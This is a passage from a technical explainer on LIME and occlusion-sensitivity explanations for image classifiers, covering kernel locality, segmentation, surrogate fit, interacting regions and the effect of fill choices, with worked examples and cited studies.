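They tested the approximation on 1,000 images by comparing the five highest-ranked superpixels from each method. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of shared superpixels divided by the number that appear in either list. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On ImageNet-type photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Random choice would give about 0.05. An index of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five. Even where the lists overlapped, the coefficients differed considerably.

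The link therefore explains LIME's behaviour well for nearly linear models, but only loosely for the large networks that people usually want to explain. It fails for models such as random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. For a differentiable network, it can still provide a check on LIME's explanation with little computation, since Garreau and Mardaoui needed only 20 gradient evaluations per image.

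### Why the default samples are barely local

The kernel is supposed to make the explanation local, but it can only reweight the masks that the program has drawn, and fair coins almost never draw a mask close to the original. The following figures are for 50 superpixels and the default bandwidth:

| Superpixels hidden | Weight of such a mask | Chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
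| 5 | 0.98 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 18 | 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 0.016 |

The chance that a random mask hides exactly one superpixel is $50/2^{50}$, because 50 of the $2^{50}$ equally likely masks do so. About 97% of the masks hide between 18 and 32. In a run of 1,000 samples, the chance that even one random mask hides between one and ten superpixels is about 1%. The photograph itself is the only nearby sample, with a weight of 1 against a total of about 500 for all the others. The coefficients thus describe pictures with roughly half their content missing. If the classifier's score for "wolf" falls close to zero once a third of the picture is hidden, nearly every sample will score close to zero, and all the coefficients will be small, even for a region that decides the prediction on the intact photograph.

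Narrowing the kernel doesn't solve this. At $\nu = 0.05$, the 999 random masks have a combined weight of only about 0.06 on average, so the ridge penalty, still at 1, outweighs the data and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Without the penalty, the regression depends on the few masks that happened to hide the fewest superpixels.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found the same dilemma in tabular LIME, the version for tables of numbers. With a very large bandwidth, a simple model has to describe the classifier globally, and with a very small one, only samples identical to the original remain, so the fit is a constant. They also showed that a poor choice of bandwidth can make an important feature vanish from the explanation, even when the model is linear. This can't happen for linear models in the image version, because Garreau and Mardaoui's formula doesn't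 contain the bandwidth, but that result doesn't extend to deep networks.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, instead move the weighting out of the regression and into the sampling. In the variant closest to LIME, the weight of a mask that hides $s$ superpixels is $e^{-s/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is again a bandwidth. Drawing fair-coin masks and giving them these weights has the same limit as drawing masks from the weighted distribution directly and counting them equally. That distribution is easy to sample, because it keeps each superpixel independently with probability

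$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

The only change to the sampler is that it keeps each superpixel with probability $q$ instead of 1/2. With $\sigma^2 = 0.455$, for example, $q$ is 0.9, so a typical mask hides five of 50 superpixels, and about 3% of masks hide exactly one. Every sample has a weight of 1, so the penalty no longer dominates the regression when the neighbourhood is narrowed. Other variants of GLIME add small random noise to the original image instead of hiding regions, so they need no fill.

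With $q = 0.9$, each superpixel is hidden in only a tenth of the samples, so the two averages that determine its coefficient are taken over unequal numbers of masks. If the surrogate's errors were as large as at $q = 0.5$, reaching the same precision would require about 2.8 times as many masks. In practice the errors tend to be smaller when the masked images are closer to the photograph, because the linear approximation covers a smaller range. As $q$ approaches 1, nearly all the masks that hide anything hide a single superpixel, and the coefficients approach the drops that occlusion would measure. The choice of $q$ therefore determines how far the explanation moves from LIME towards occlusion, and users of GLIME should report it.

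### Choosing the segmentation

The segmentation limits how finely LIME can assign scores, since every part of a superpixel gets the same score. Quickshift, the default, treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups the points around the places where they are densest. The number of superpixels depends on the image and the settings. SLIC, the usual alternative, runs k-means clustering in the same five dimensions, and the user chooses an approximate number of segments. Its superpixels are more compact and more even in size than quickshift's.

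The segmentation settings matter as much as the algorithm. The LIME package runs quickshift with a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a colour ratio of 0.2. visualime, another implementation, uses 5, 6 and 0.7. A smaller maximum distance stops quickshift from joining distant pixels and produces more superpixels. For SLIC, visualime sets a target of 250 segments. The right choice is, as its documentation says, "highly use-case specific", so users have to find it themselves.

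If the image is divided into too few segments, each superpixel mixes the evidence with its surroundings, as an oversized occlusion patch does. Too many segments spread the classifier's evidence over several superpixels, and the shape-detector result shows how quickly coefficients can shrink when the classifier depends on all the pieces. More segments also mean more coefficients to estimate. With 250 segments and 1,000 samples, there are only four samples for each coefficient.

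In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied scanned documents, for which superpixels are particularly unsuitable. The content of a scanned invoice is in lines of text, columns and tables rather than objects with coloured outlines, and quickshift and SLIC cut it into irregular fragments. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions on invoices, budgets and forms, three classes that it often confused. Besides the two superpixel algorithms, they tried text boxes from optical character recognition, regular grids, and combinations of the two. They kept all other settings the same throughout, but used a black fill, a Euclidean distance and no ridge penalty instead of LIME's defaults.

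The table gives averages for six of their nine segmentations. Repeatability is the rank correlation between runs with different random masks, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the class score that the surrogate model reproduces. Higher is better in every column except deletion.

| Segmentation | Repeatability | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
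| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes scored best on both insertion and deletion, and by a wide margin on insertion. Telnoff and colleagues attribute the advantage of the document-aware segmentations to their fit with the structure of the page. However, a 4 × 4 grid, drawn without regard to the text, had the best repeatability and beat both superpixel methods on $R^2$ and insertion. The grid has only 16 regions, and Telnoff and colleagues found that repeatability fell as the number of regions rose. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes brought repeatability below that of SLIC. Some of the benefit must therefore come from having fewer unknowns.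 The insertion and deletion scores should also be compared with caution, because each test steps through the regions of its own segmentation, and a method with large regions reveals more of the page at every step.

Telnoff and colleagues' most practical result concerns a shortcut that earlier studies had found in RVL-CDIP, where many documents carry identification codes specific to a class and classifiers rely on them. They examined 60 documents by hand. In 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC, the code was among the top five superpixels in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, and the worst was 71. They attribute the low ranks to the size of the SLIC superpixels, which merged the small code with the blank paper around it.

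A person checking the SLIC maps would probably have missed the shortcut in those 10 documents. However, the comparison started from the documents where text boxes succeeded, and Telnoff and colleagues do not report how many codes SLIC ranked first and text boxes missed. They also do not report covering the code in each of the 15 documents to confirm that the prediction depended on it. The study does show that changing only the segmentation can move a small region from first place to the bottom of the list. It therefore helps to give any suspected feature, such as a logo, a timestamp or a planted trigger, its own segment, which the package allows through a custom segmentation function.

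### Checking the surrogate's fit

LIME returns coefficients whether or not the surrogate model resembles the classifier. The package also returns two numbers for judging the fit, the weighted $R^2$ (as *score*) and the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered photograph (as *local_pred*). The shape detector shows how they behave when the fit deteriorates. If the classifier needs $p$ superpixels at the same time and all masks count equally, the exact values are:

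| Superpixels needed | Coefficient of each | $R^2$ | Surrogate's prediction for the photograph (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

In every row the right superpixels have the largest coefficients, so the ranking can be correct even when $R^2$ is low, at least with enough samples. Each coefficient still equals the average difference in score between pictures where the superpixel is visible and pictures where it is hidden, but it is a poor guide to any particular picture. In the last row, hiding one of the five superpixels lowers the score from 1 to 0, while the coefficient implies a drop of 0.06. A procedure that uses only the ranking might still work, but one that removes regions until their coefficients add up to some total would fail.

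A high $R^2$ can mislead as well. The code computes it on the same masks that it used for the fit, and a regression with many coefficients can fit noise. For pure noise and equal weights, the expected $R^2$ without a penalty is

$$\frac{d}{n - 1}$$

With 50 superpixels this is 0.05 for 1,000 samples but 0.34 for the 150 samples that DEEL uses. A fairer test is to draw another 200 masks, run the classifier on them and compute $R^2$ for those alone. According to the documentation of eli5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, a high score may only mean that the generated samples were too easy and uniform, or that the kernel gave most of them very low weights. Even a genuine fit doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. In Telnoff and colleagues' experiment, the segmentation that used text boxes and treated the rest of the page as one region had both the highest $R^2$ and the worst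 deletion score of the nine segmentations.

No accepted $R^2$ threshold separates a good fit from a bad one. The best average in that experiment was 0.571, so requiring 0.9 would reject nearly every explanation of a deep network. Comparing the surrogate's prediction for the photograph with the classifier's actual score is more informative. If the classifier gives "wolf" 0.99 and the surrogate predicts 0.45, the surrogate has failed to fit the image it was supposed to explain. This can happen even when $R^2$ on the masked copies is fairly high, because the default samples lie so far from the photograph.

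Sometimes the problem is the number that the surrogate has to predict. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) describe an extreme case: a network that estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant. If a mask moves the estimate from 23:50 to 00:10, the true change is 20 minutes, but a linear regression on the hours is fitted to a change of nearly 24 hours. They solve this by fitting separate regressions to the sine and cosine of the time and then combining the coefficients.

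Classifiers have a milder version of the problem. Bin Zaqy and Bent note that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a surrogate fitted to one logit can give weight to a region that has no effect on the prediction. Fitting to probabilities avoids this, but probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1, so log-odds are often the better target. The package is designed for a function that returns probabilities, but a user can pass one that returns log-odds and compare how well each surrogate fits on fresh masks.

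Finally, the user can test the coefficients on the photograph by hiding each of the top five superpixels on its own and then all five together, which takes six forward passes on top of the 1,000. If the coefficients predict a combined drop of 0.60 and the score falls by 0.58, they are a fair guide to how the classifier behaves near this image with this fill. If the score barely moves, the map describes the classifier's behavior on the half-hidden pictures and should not guide any change to the intact one.

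## Where the two methods disagree about the same classifier

Occlusion and LIME can score a region differently, even with the same regions, fill and class score, when the effect of one region depends on whether another is visible. An invented example with three regions shows how.

### "Either" and "both"

The husky photograph has three regions: the snow in front, the snow behind and the dog. Classifier A gives "wolf" a score of 0.9 if at least one area of snow is visible, while classifier B gives 0.9 only if both are. Otherwise, each gives 0.1. Neither classifier uses the dog.

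For classifier A, hiding either the front or the back snow leaves the other visible, so the score stays at 0.9. The dog never affects the score, so the occlusion drops for the front snow, back snow and dog are (0, 0, 0). For classifier B, hiding either area of snow lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, so the drops are (0.8, 0.8, 0).

For LIME, three regions allow only eight masks, so the regression can use all of them. Suppose that they count equally and that there is no ridge penalty. Each coefficient is then the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. For classifier A, the four masks that keep the front snow all score 0.9. Of the four that hide it, two keep the back snow and score 0.9, and two hide it and score 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The coefficient is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For classifier B, the two averages are 0.5 and 0.1, and the coefficient is again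 0.4. The back snow gets the same value by symmetry and the dog gets 0, so LIME returns (0.4, 0.4, 0) for both classifiers. With $z_1$ for the front snow and $z_2$ for the back snow, the complete surrogate models are

$$g_A(z) = 0.3 + 0.4 z_1 + 0.4 z_2 \qquad g_B(z) = -0.1 + 0.4 z_1 + 0.4 z_2$$

Only the intercepts differ. The table compares the surrogates with the real scores, which are the same whether or not the dog is visible.

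| Visible snow | A, score | A, surrogate | B, score | B, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| One area | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Every prediction is off by 0.2, so the mean squared error is 0.04 for both classifiers. The scores also have the same variance, 0.12, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.04/0.12 = 2/3 for both. A user therefore cannot tell the "either" classifier from the "both" classifier by looking at the coefficients and the quality of the fit.

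Occlusion does distinguish the two classifiers, but its map for A is identical to the map for a classifier that ignores the picture. In this example, occlusion assigns no importance to duplicated evidence, while LIME assigns importance to the regions without showing whether they can substitute for each other or are needed together.

The surrogate's prediction for the intact photograph provides some of the missing information. It is too high for A (1.1) and too low for B (0.7). A prediction that is too high suggests that regions duplicate each other, and one that is too low suggests that they work only together. Both kinds of dependence can occur in a real photograph and cancel each other's effect on the prediction, so the error is only a hint.

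LIME's advantage on duplicated evidence also shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If any one of $p$ regions is enough for a score of 0.9, removing one of them matters only in masks that hide all the others. The coefficient of each is

$$\frac{0.8}{2^{p-1}}$$

which is 0.4 for two copies but only 0.05 for five. This is the same halving that Garreau and Mardaoui found for a shape that extends over several superpixels, where the detector needs all the pieces. Under equal weights, the two opposite situations always produce the same coefficients.

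### A real photograph with duplicated evidence

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, describe a photograph that Inception v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided it into 11 segments, and LIME gave its largest coefficients, 0.4 and 0.3, to two adjacent segments. With only the higher-scoring segment visible, the probability was still 77%. Adding the second raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points where the coefficient implied 30.

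One of the two segments is nearly sufficient alone, so they behave more like the snow areas in classifier A than like those in B. However, Sokol and Flach filled the hidden segments with their mean colours, which can leave the dog's outline visible. With a black fill and the same single segment visible, the network's top prediction was "Siberian husky", at 59%. Some of the apparent duplication between the segments may therefore come from the mean-colour fill.

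Their remedy is to replace the linear surrogate with a regression tree, which predicts the score through a series of yes-or-no questions. For classifier A, the tree would first check whether the front snow is visible and, if not, whether the back snow is. Its three outcomes reproduce all eight scores exactly. A tree for B would be just as small and visibly different. However, a tree doesn't directly provide one score per region, which most guided procedures need as input. Reducing the tree to one importance score per region could lose the distinction between A and B again.

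The regression can also include a term for each pair of regions. Classifier A is $0.1 + 0.8z_1 + 0.8z_2 - 0.8z_1z_2$ and B is $0.1 + 0.8z_1z_2$, so the sign of the $z_1z_2$ coefficient distinguishes them. But 50 superpixels form 1,225 pairs, too many to fit with LIME's default 1,000 samples without a strong penalty, so pairwise terms are practical only for a short list of suspected regions.

### The same masked images, summarised differently

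The framework of Covert and colleagues describes an explanation method by three choices: how to remove regions, which output to measure and how to summarise the results. In the snow example, occlusion sensitivity and LIME remove regions in the same way and measure the same output, so their disagreement comes entirely from how they summarise the results.

Covert and colleagues treat the scores on masked images as a cooperative game, in which the regions are players and the class score is what a group of players earns together. Game theory offers several ways to divide the earnings, and some of them match explanation methods. For either area of snow, they give:

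| Summary | What it compares | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one region | The full image with the image lacking the region | 0 | 0.8 |
| Add one region | The region alone with an empty image | 0.8 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | The scores with and without the region, averaged over all masks of the others | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | The same, averaged over all orders in which regions could appear | 0.4 | 0.4 |

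Occlusion uses the first summary. LIME with equal weights and no penalty gives the Banzhaf value. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, because it accounts for interactions and its scores add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full and the empty image. They warn that removing regions one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal together, as happens with classifier A. But the Shapley value can't separate A from B either. Any method that gives each region a single score by averaging over the states of the other regions is likely to have this problem.

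Running the first two summaries together does separate them, and for 50 regions it takes 102 forward passes, about a tenth of LIME's default. However, adding one region at a time gives the classifier an image made almost entirely of fill, and a single superpixel out of 50 may be too little for it to recognise anything, so the comparison works better with 10 or 15 large regions.

Merging regions is another useful check. If the front and back snow become one region, hiding it lowers the score by 0.8 for both classifiers, and LIME also gives it 0.8. The Banzhaf value of a region formed from two others is always the sum of their values, but occlusion drops do not always add up this way. Merging turns two drops of 0 into one of 0.8 for classifier A, and two drops of 0.8 into one of 0.8 for classifier B. Therefore, if a region matters on a coarse occlusion map but its parts all score near zero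 on a finer map, it probably contains duplicated evidence.

### From LIME to occlusion by narrowing the kernel

Covert and colleagues show that LIME's regression returns the occlusion drops exactly if it has no penalty and gives weight only to masks that hide at most one region. LIME's own kernel gives every mask a nonzero weight, so this result does not directly apply to it. The following derivation extends the result to that kernel, assuming no penalty and a regression on every possible mask.

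Let $\pi_s$ be the weight of a mask that hides $s$ regions, and let $a_i$ be the occlusion drop for region $i$. Consider the linear model that uses these drops as its coefficients:

$$g^*(z) = f(\text{all regions}) - \sum_i a_i (1 - z_i)$$

It matches the classifier's score for the intact image and for every image with one region hidden. All its errors come from masks that hide two or more regions, none of which has a weight above $\pi_2$. If $C$ is the sum of its squared errors on those masks, its weighted error is at most $\pi_2 C$. LIME's best fit $g$ minimises the weighted error, so it can't exceed this bound either. Neither can any single term in the sum, including the one for the mask $z^{(i)}$ that hides only region $i$:

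$$\pi_1 \left( f(z^{(i)}) - g(z^{(i)}) \right)^2 \le \pi_2 C$$

The fit's error on that mask is therefore at most $\sqrt{C\pi_2/\pi_1}$. Its error on the intact image is at most $\sqrt{C\pi_2}$, which is no larger, because $\pi_1$ is at most 1. LIME's coefficient $w_i$ is the difference between the surrogate's predictions for these two images, so

$$|w_i - a_i| \le 2\sqrt{C\,\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}}$$

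With the default kernel formula, where $D_s$ is the distance for a mask hiding $s$ regions, the ratio is

$$\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} = \exp\left( -\frac{D_2^2 - D_1^2}{2\nu^2} \right)$$

and it goes to zero as the width $\nu$ does. The coefficients therefore approach the occlusion drops.

For the three-region example, solving the weighted regression gives these coefficients for either area of snow:

| Kernel width | Classifier A | Classifier B |
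|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.185 | 0.615 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.799 |
| Limit at zero | 0 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 0.8 because the sum of A's and B's scores is a linear function of the visible snow. LIME reproduces linear functions at any kernel width, and its explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, as Garreau and Mardaoui showed. A narrower kernel therefore lowers one classifier's coefficient by as much as it raises the other's. At the default width, the dog's coefficient is −0.006 for A and 0.006 for B, a small artefact of the uneven weights.

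With three regions, the default kernel separates the two classifiers fairly well. Adding 47 irrelevant superpixels almost eliminates the separation. Nearly all masks then hide about half the picture and have similar weights, so the coefficients are about 0.39 for A and 0.41 for B. That difference is too small to interpret when the masks are a random sample.

Running occlusion on the superpixels is a better way to get the narrow-kernel limit, because a random sample almost never contains the masks that a narrow kernel relies on. GLIME, which keeps each superpixel with a chosen probability $q$, gives values in between. Its equal-weight coefficients are $0.8(1-q)$ for A and $0.8q$ for B, so at $q = 0.9$ they are 0.08 and 0.72. Coefficients that fall when $q$ is raised from 0.5 to 0.9 suggest duplicated evidence, and coefficients that rise suggest regions that need each other.

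### When the class covers much of the image

Satellite images often repeat the same evidence many times. A field of crops looks much the same throughout, and the classifier may need only one part of it. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined occlusion, LIME and three other explainers on land-cover images that can each have several labels. They argue that both occlusion and LIME underrate a class that covers much of the image.

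The argument is that an occlusion patch smaller than the area of the class may leave enough of the class visible to keep the score high. With LIME, the score stays high unless a mask hides most of the superpixels, so the regression is fitted to mostly high scores and has little variation to explain. No single superpixel has a strong effect, and the regression's penalty shrinks the coefficients further. Klotz and colleagues expect this problem to be less severe in ordinary photographs, where a distinctive part such as a silhouette often occurs only once.

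An invented example shows how severe this could be. Suppose that farmland fills all 15 superpixels of an image, the number Klotz and colleagues used, and that any three visible superpixels are enough to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Out of 1,000 random masks, only about four would leave fewer than three visible. If LIME weighted the masks equally, each superpixel's true coefficient would be 0.004, which sampling noise could easily hide. Occlusion would give exactly zero everywhere. The two maps would agree in suggesting that the farmland hardly matters.

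The evidence from real images is weaker than the argument. In one image, covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the farmland score from 0.90 to 0.99, and with most of the image black the score was still 0.38. The farmland left uncovered can explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. Klotz and colleagues also use this image to show what an unsuitable fill can do, so it can't separate the effect of the remaining farmland from that of the black fill. A second farmland image is more persuasive. They removed its pixels from most to least important, as ranked by Grad-CAM, the gradient-based method. The score was 0.98 after they removed 10% of the pixels, 0.64 after 50% and 0.31 after 90%. These two examples don't establish how often either method underrates a large class.

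Other results of theirs favour occlusion. For an image of forest, the occlusion map marked the whole forest evenly, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network, marked only a small part. Occlusion also had the best average of the five explainers on the Faithfulness Estimate, with 0.73 over three datasets, compared with 0.60 for LIME and 0.40 for random maps. This measures how well the scores an explainer gives to pixels correlate with the fall in the class score when those pixels are removed. On a second measure, which removes whole segments, occlusion and LIME both scored 0.58.

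Neither result is conclusive. An even map may have the right shape although all the drops are tiny, particularly if the program stretches the colours. Klotz and colleagues point out that the Faithfulness Estimate also removes pixels, so duplicated evidence affects it just as it affects occlusion. They tested the reliability of ten measures by adding noise to images and models, and this one scored only 0.56 out of 1. The settings also matter, because their 50-pixel patch covered 17% of the smaller images (120 pixels wide) but only 4% of the larger ones (256 pixels wide), which made the test quite different for the two sizes.

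### What a program that deletes the top region would do

Suppose a program tries to remove the evidence for "wolf" by deleting the region with the highest score. For classifier B, it deletes one of the snow areas and the "wolf" score falls to 0.1, whether it uses occlusion or LIME.

For classifier A, occlusion scores all three regions zero. A program that requires a positive score deletes nothing and may report that the image contains no evidence for "wolf". A program that always deletes something has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first region in the list, and could delete the dog. A program guided by LIME correctly deletes one area of snow, but the classifier's score stays at 0.9. If the program then treats the snow as unimportant, it is mistaken, even though LIME ranked the regions correctly.

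Computing a new map after each deletion would solve this for classifier A. After one area of snow is deleted, both methods give the other a score of 0.8, and deleting that area too lowers "wolf" to 0.1. The loop always reaches the second deletion with LIME, but with occlusion it may stop before the first. Deleting LIME's top two regions together would also work for A. For B, it would remove an area of snow that the program could have kept, including some of the picture's legitimate content.

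The program can also compare the predicted fall in the score with the actual fall, which takes one forward pass to measure. LIME's coefficient predicts a fall of 0.4 in both cases. For A the score doesn't change, which suggests that other regions carry the same evidence and that the program should continue. For B the score falls by 0.8, so the program can stop.

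## Choosing what replaces a hidden region

In the invented snow examples, hiding the snow removed only the evidence of snow. In practice, a classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the hidden region must be filled with something, such as a grey patch, and the classifier processes that fill as part of the image. Every score that occlusion or LIME records therefore reflects both the loss of the hidden evidence and the classifier's response to the fill.

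Let $x$ be the husky photograph, $x'$ the copy with grey over the front snow, and $x^*$ a photograph of the same scene with bare ground there instead. The drop that occlusion measures is

$$f(x) - f(x') = \left[ f(x) - f(x^*) \right] + \left[ f(x^*) - f(x') \right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence, and the second is the effect of the grey. If the three images scored 0.90, 0.40 and 0.70 in that order (invented figures), the lost evidence would account for 0.20 of the 0.50 drop and the grey for 0.30. The user can measure only the total drop, because $x^*$ doesn't exist. Even imagining $x^*$ requires a choice, since the ground could be soil or grass.

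A network can react strongly to a grey square because of distribution shift, a difference between the images it learned from and those it has to classify. Ordinary photographs seldom contain grey squares, so training does little to teach a network to ignore them. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting systematic errors missingness bias, in which a model responds to the masking pattern instead of the visible part of the image.

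If the classifier reacted equally to every grey patch, occlusion's ranking of regions would not change, because every drop in score would grow by the same amount. LIME's ranking would also stay the same, given enough samples, if the reaction depended only on how many regions were missing. The rankings become unreliable when grey stands out more against dark trees than against snow, or when the reaction is so strong that the score is near zero under almost every mask. LIME is more exposed to the second problem because a typical LIME mask hides about half the image, while a 32 by 32 pixel patch covers only 2% of a 224 by 224 image.

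### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Jain and colleagues divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gradually removed them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. With half the patches gone, its predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. With only a quarter of the image black, the predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph.

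A vision transformer can avoid the fill. It cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tokens of hidden patches can be dropped. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters slide over a complete grid. As more of the image was hidden, the transformer ViT-S with dropped tokens kept its original prediction for much longer than ResNet-50 did, and its new predictions were usually still related to the old ones. Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, since ViT-S also showed far less bias than ResNet-50 when its patches were blacked out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast on example images, which ResNet-50 misclassified after masking but transformers with dropped tokens classified correctly.

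A black fill can still distort a transformer's predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Masking generally shifted its predictions towards "healthy", even when they spared the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. An occlusion map for "tumour" could therefore give positive scores to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis.

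To test how the bias affects LIME, Jain and colleagues explained ResNet-50's predictions with eight fill colours, including black, white, pure red and cyan. Across all 28 pairs of colours, the highest-ranked patches overlapped barely more than those of random explanations. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise. The study used 1,000 masks for 196 patches, about five per coefficient, so the rankings would have differed somewhat even if colour had no effect, unless all eight runs shared the same masks. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly when tokens were dropped, but this is not evidence that they were faithful, because the fill colour was never used.

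A second test removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, the LIME ranking computed for that model did no better than a random ranking or the one computed for the transformer. On the transformer, its own LIME ranking clearly beat both a random ranking and the one computed for ResNet-50. The black patches also disturbed this test, so the ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that LIME's explanations for that model were worthless.

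Training can reduce the bias. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, LIME explanations of the retrained network outperformed the others. But retraining produces a different network, whose explanation may not hold for the original, so it is more useful for building a classifier than for auditing a finished one.

### Black, mean colour, blur and noise

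The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that there is no consensus on the best way to erase information from an image, and suggests blurring and inpainting, which generates new content, as good candidates. Changing the colour alone helps little, since Jain and colleagues also tried the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and got results close to those for black.

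Blurring reduced ResNet-50's bias without eliminating it, but it also hid less of the image's content. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 images completely, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. An occlusion map made with this blur can miss any evidence that survives it, including colours and coarse shapes. If the husky classifier needs only a pale area at the bottom of the picture, blurring the snow may leave its score almost unchanged.

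In another experiment, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in four ways and ran the Inception-v3 network on the results:

| Fill over the bird | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They summarise this by saying that blurred or greyed-out objects remain three times more recognisable than inpainted ones, which is true for blur, but the ratio for grey is only 1.5. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but it isn't necessarily the best fill. The network may have failed because the noise looked strange rather than because the bird was missing, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes.

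Sokol and Flach point out that LIME's default fill, the mean colour of each superpixel, barely changes a small or uniform segment and turns snow into an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. They also ran LIME on their "Eskimo dog" photograph with the same random masks, changing only the fill from mean colour to black. The coefficients of the two most important segments changed from 0.409 and 0.326 to 0.299 and 0.332, which reversed their order.

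Sokol and Flach argue that this sensitivity casts doubt on the importance of snow in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky example. The criticism goes too far, because Sokol and Flach explained a general-purpose network, not the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to rely on snow. A fill that resembles snow would also make LIME underrate the snow, not overrate it. The demonstration does show that a classifier may use the snow even when a mean-colour explanation leaves it out.

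### When the outline gives the object away

Shape leakage occurs when the outline of a hidden region reveals what was there. If grey replaces a husky, for example, the grey patch still has the husky's shape. LIME is particularly prone to this because superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects. An occlusion square also adds edges, but they don't normally trace the object.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, give an example in which no simple colour worked. The InceptionV3 network labelled a photograph "band-aid", and they ran LIME with eight deterministic fills:

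- the mean colour of the superpixel, of the whole image, or of the neighbouring superpixels;
- black;
- the median colour of the pixels at the image border, or of the superpixels there;
- the median of the neighbouring superpixels' mean colours, or of all the superpixels' mean colours.

None of the eight ranked the band-aid first, although the gradient of the class score suggested that it influenced the prediction. Lindl and colleagues say that LIME struggles when the fill resembles the original colour or when the region's shape reveals its content. A black fill can solve the first problem for a pale band-aid, but it leaves a black strip whose shape may still reveal what was there.

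They chose this photograph because default LIME failed on it, so it doesn't show how often shape leakage matters. A user who suspects leakage can cover the object with a rectangle that extends well past its edges, which takes one forward pass. If the rectangle lowers the score much more than hiding the superpixel did, the object's outline may have been keeping the score up. Covering another part of the picture with a rectangle of the same size helps check whether the larger fill alone is causing the drop.

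### Generated fills

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a gap in an image with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen used one, DeepFill-v1, in place of the grey fill in both occlusion and LIME, and left the rest of each method unchanged. They called the LIME version LIME-G.

When occlusion covered a 53-pixel patch outside the box around the object, the probability changed by an average of 0.09 with grey and 0.04 with inpainting, over 1,000 images. Backgrounds can be real evidence, so the right value isn't necessarily zero, but the difference suggests that part of the change with grey came from the fill itself.

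For LIME, they looked at the top labels of 100,000 masked copies of 200 images. When grey filled the hidden regions, about 20.5% of the copies received one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. The labels of the inpainted copies were spread almost evenly over the classes. Any LIME user can make the same check without additional forward passes, because the classifier has already labelled every masked copy. If hundreds of copies of the husky photograph are labelled "jigsaw puzzle", the fill is strongly affecting the classifier's output.

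The table gives their accuracy results on ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn from the map misses the labelled object. The deletion score comes from the test Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE. Lower values are better throughout the table.

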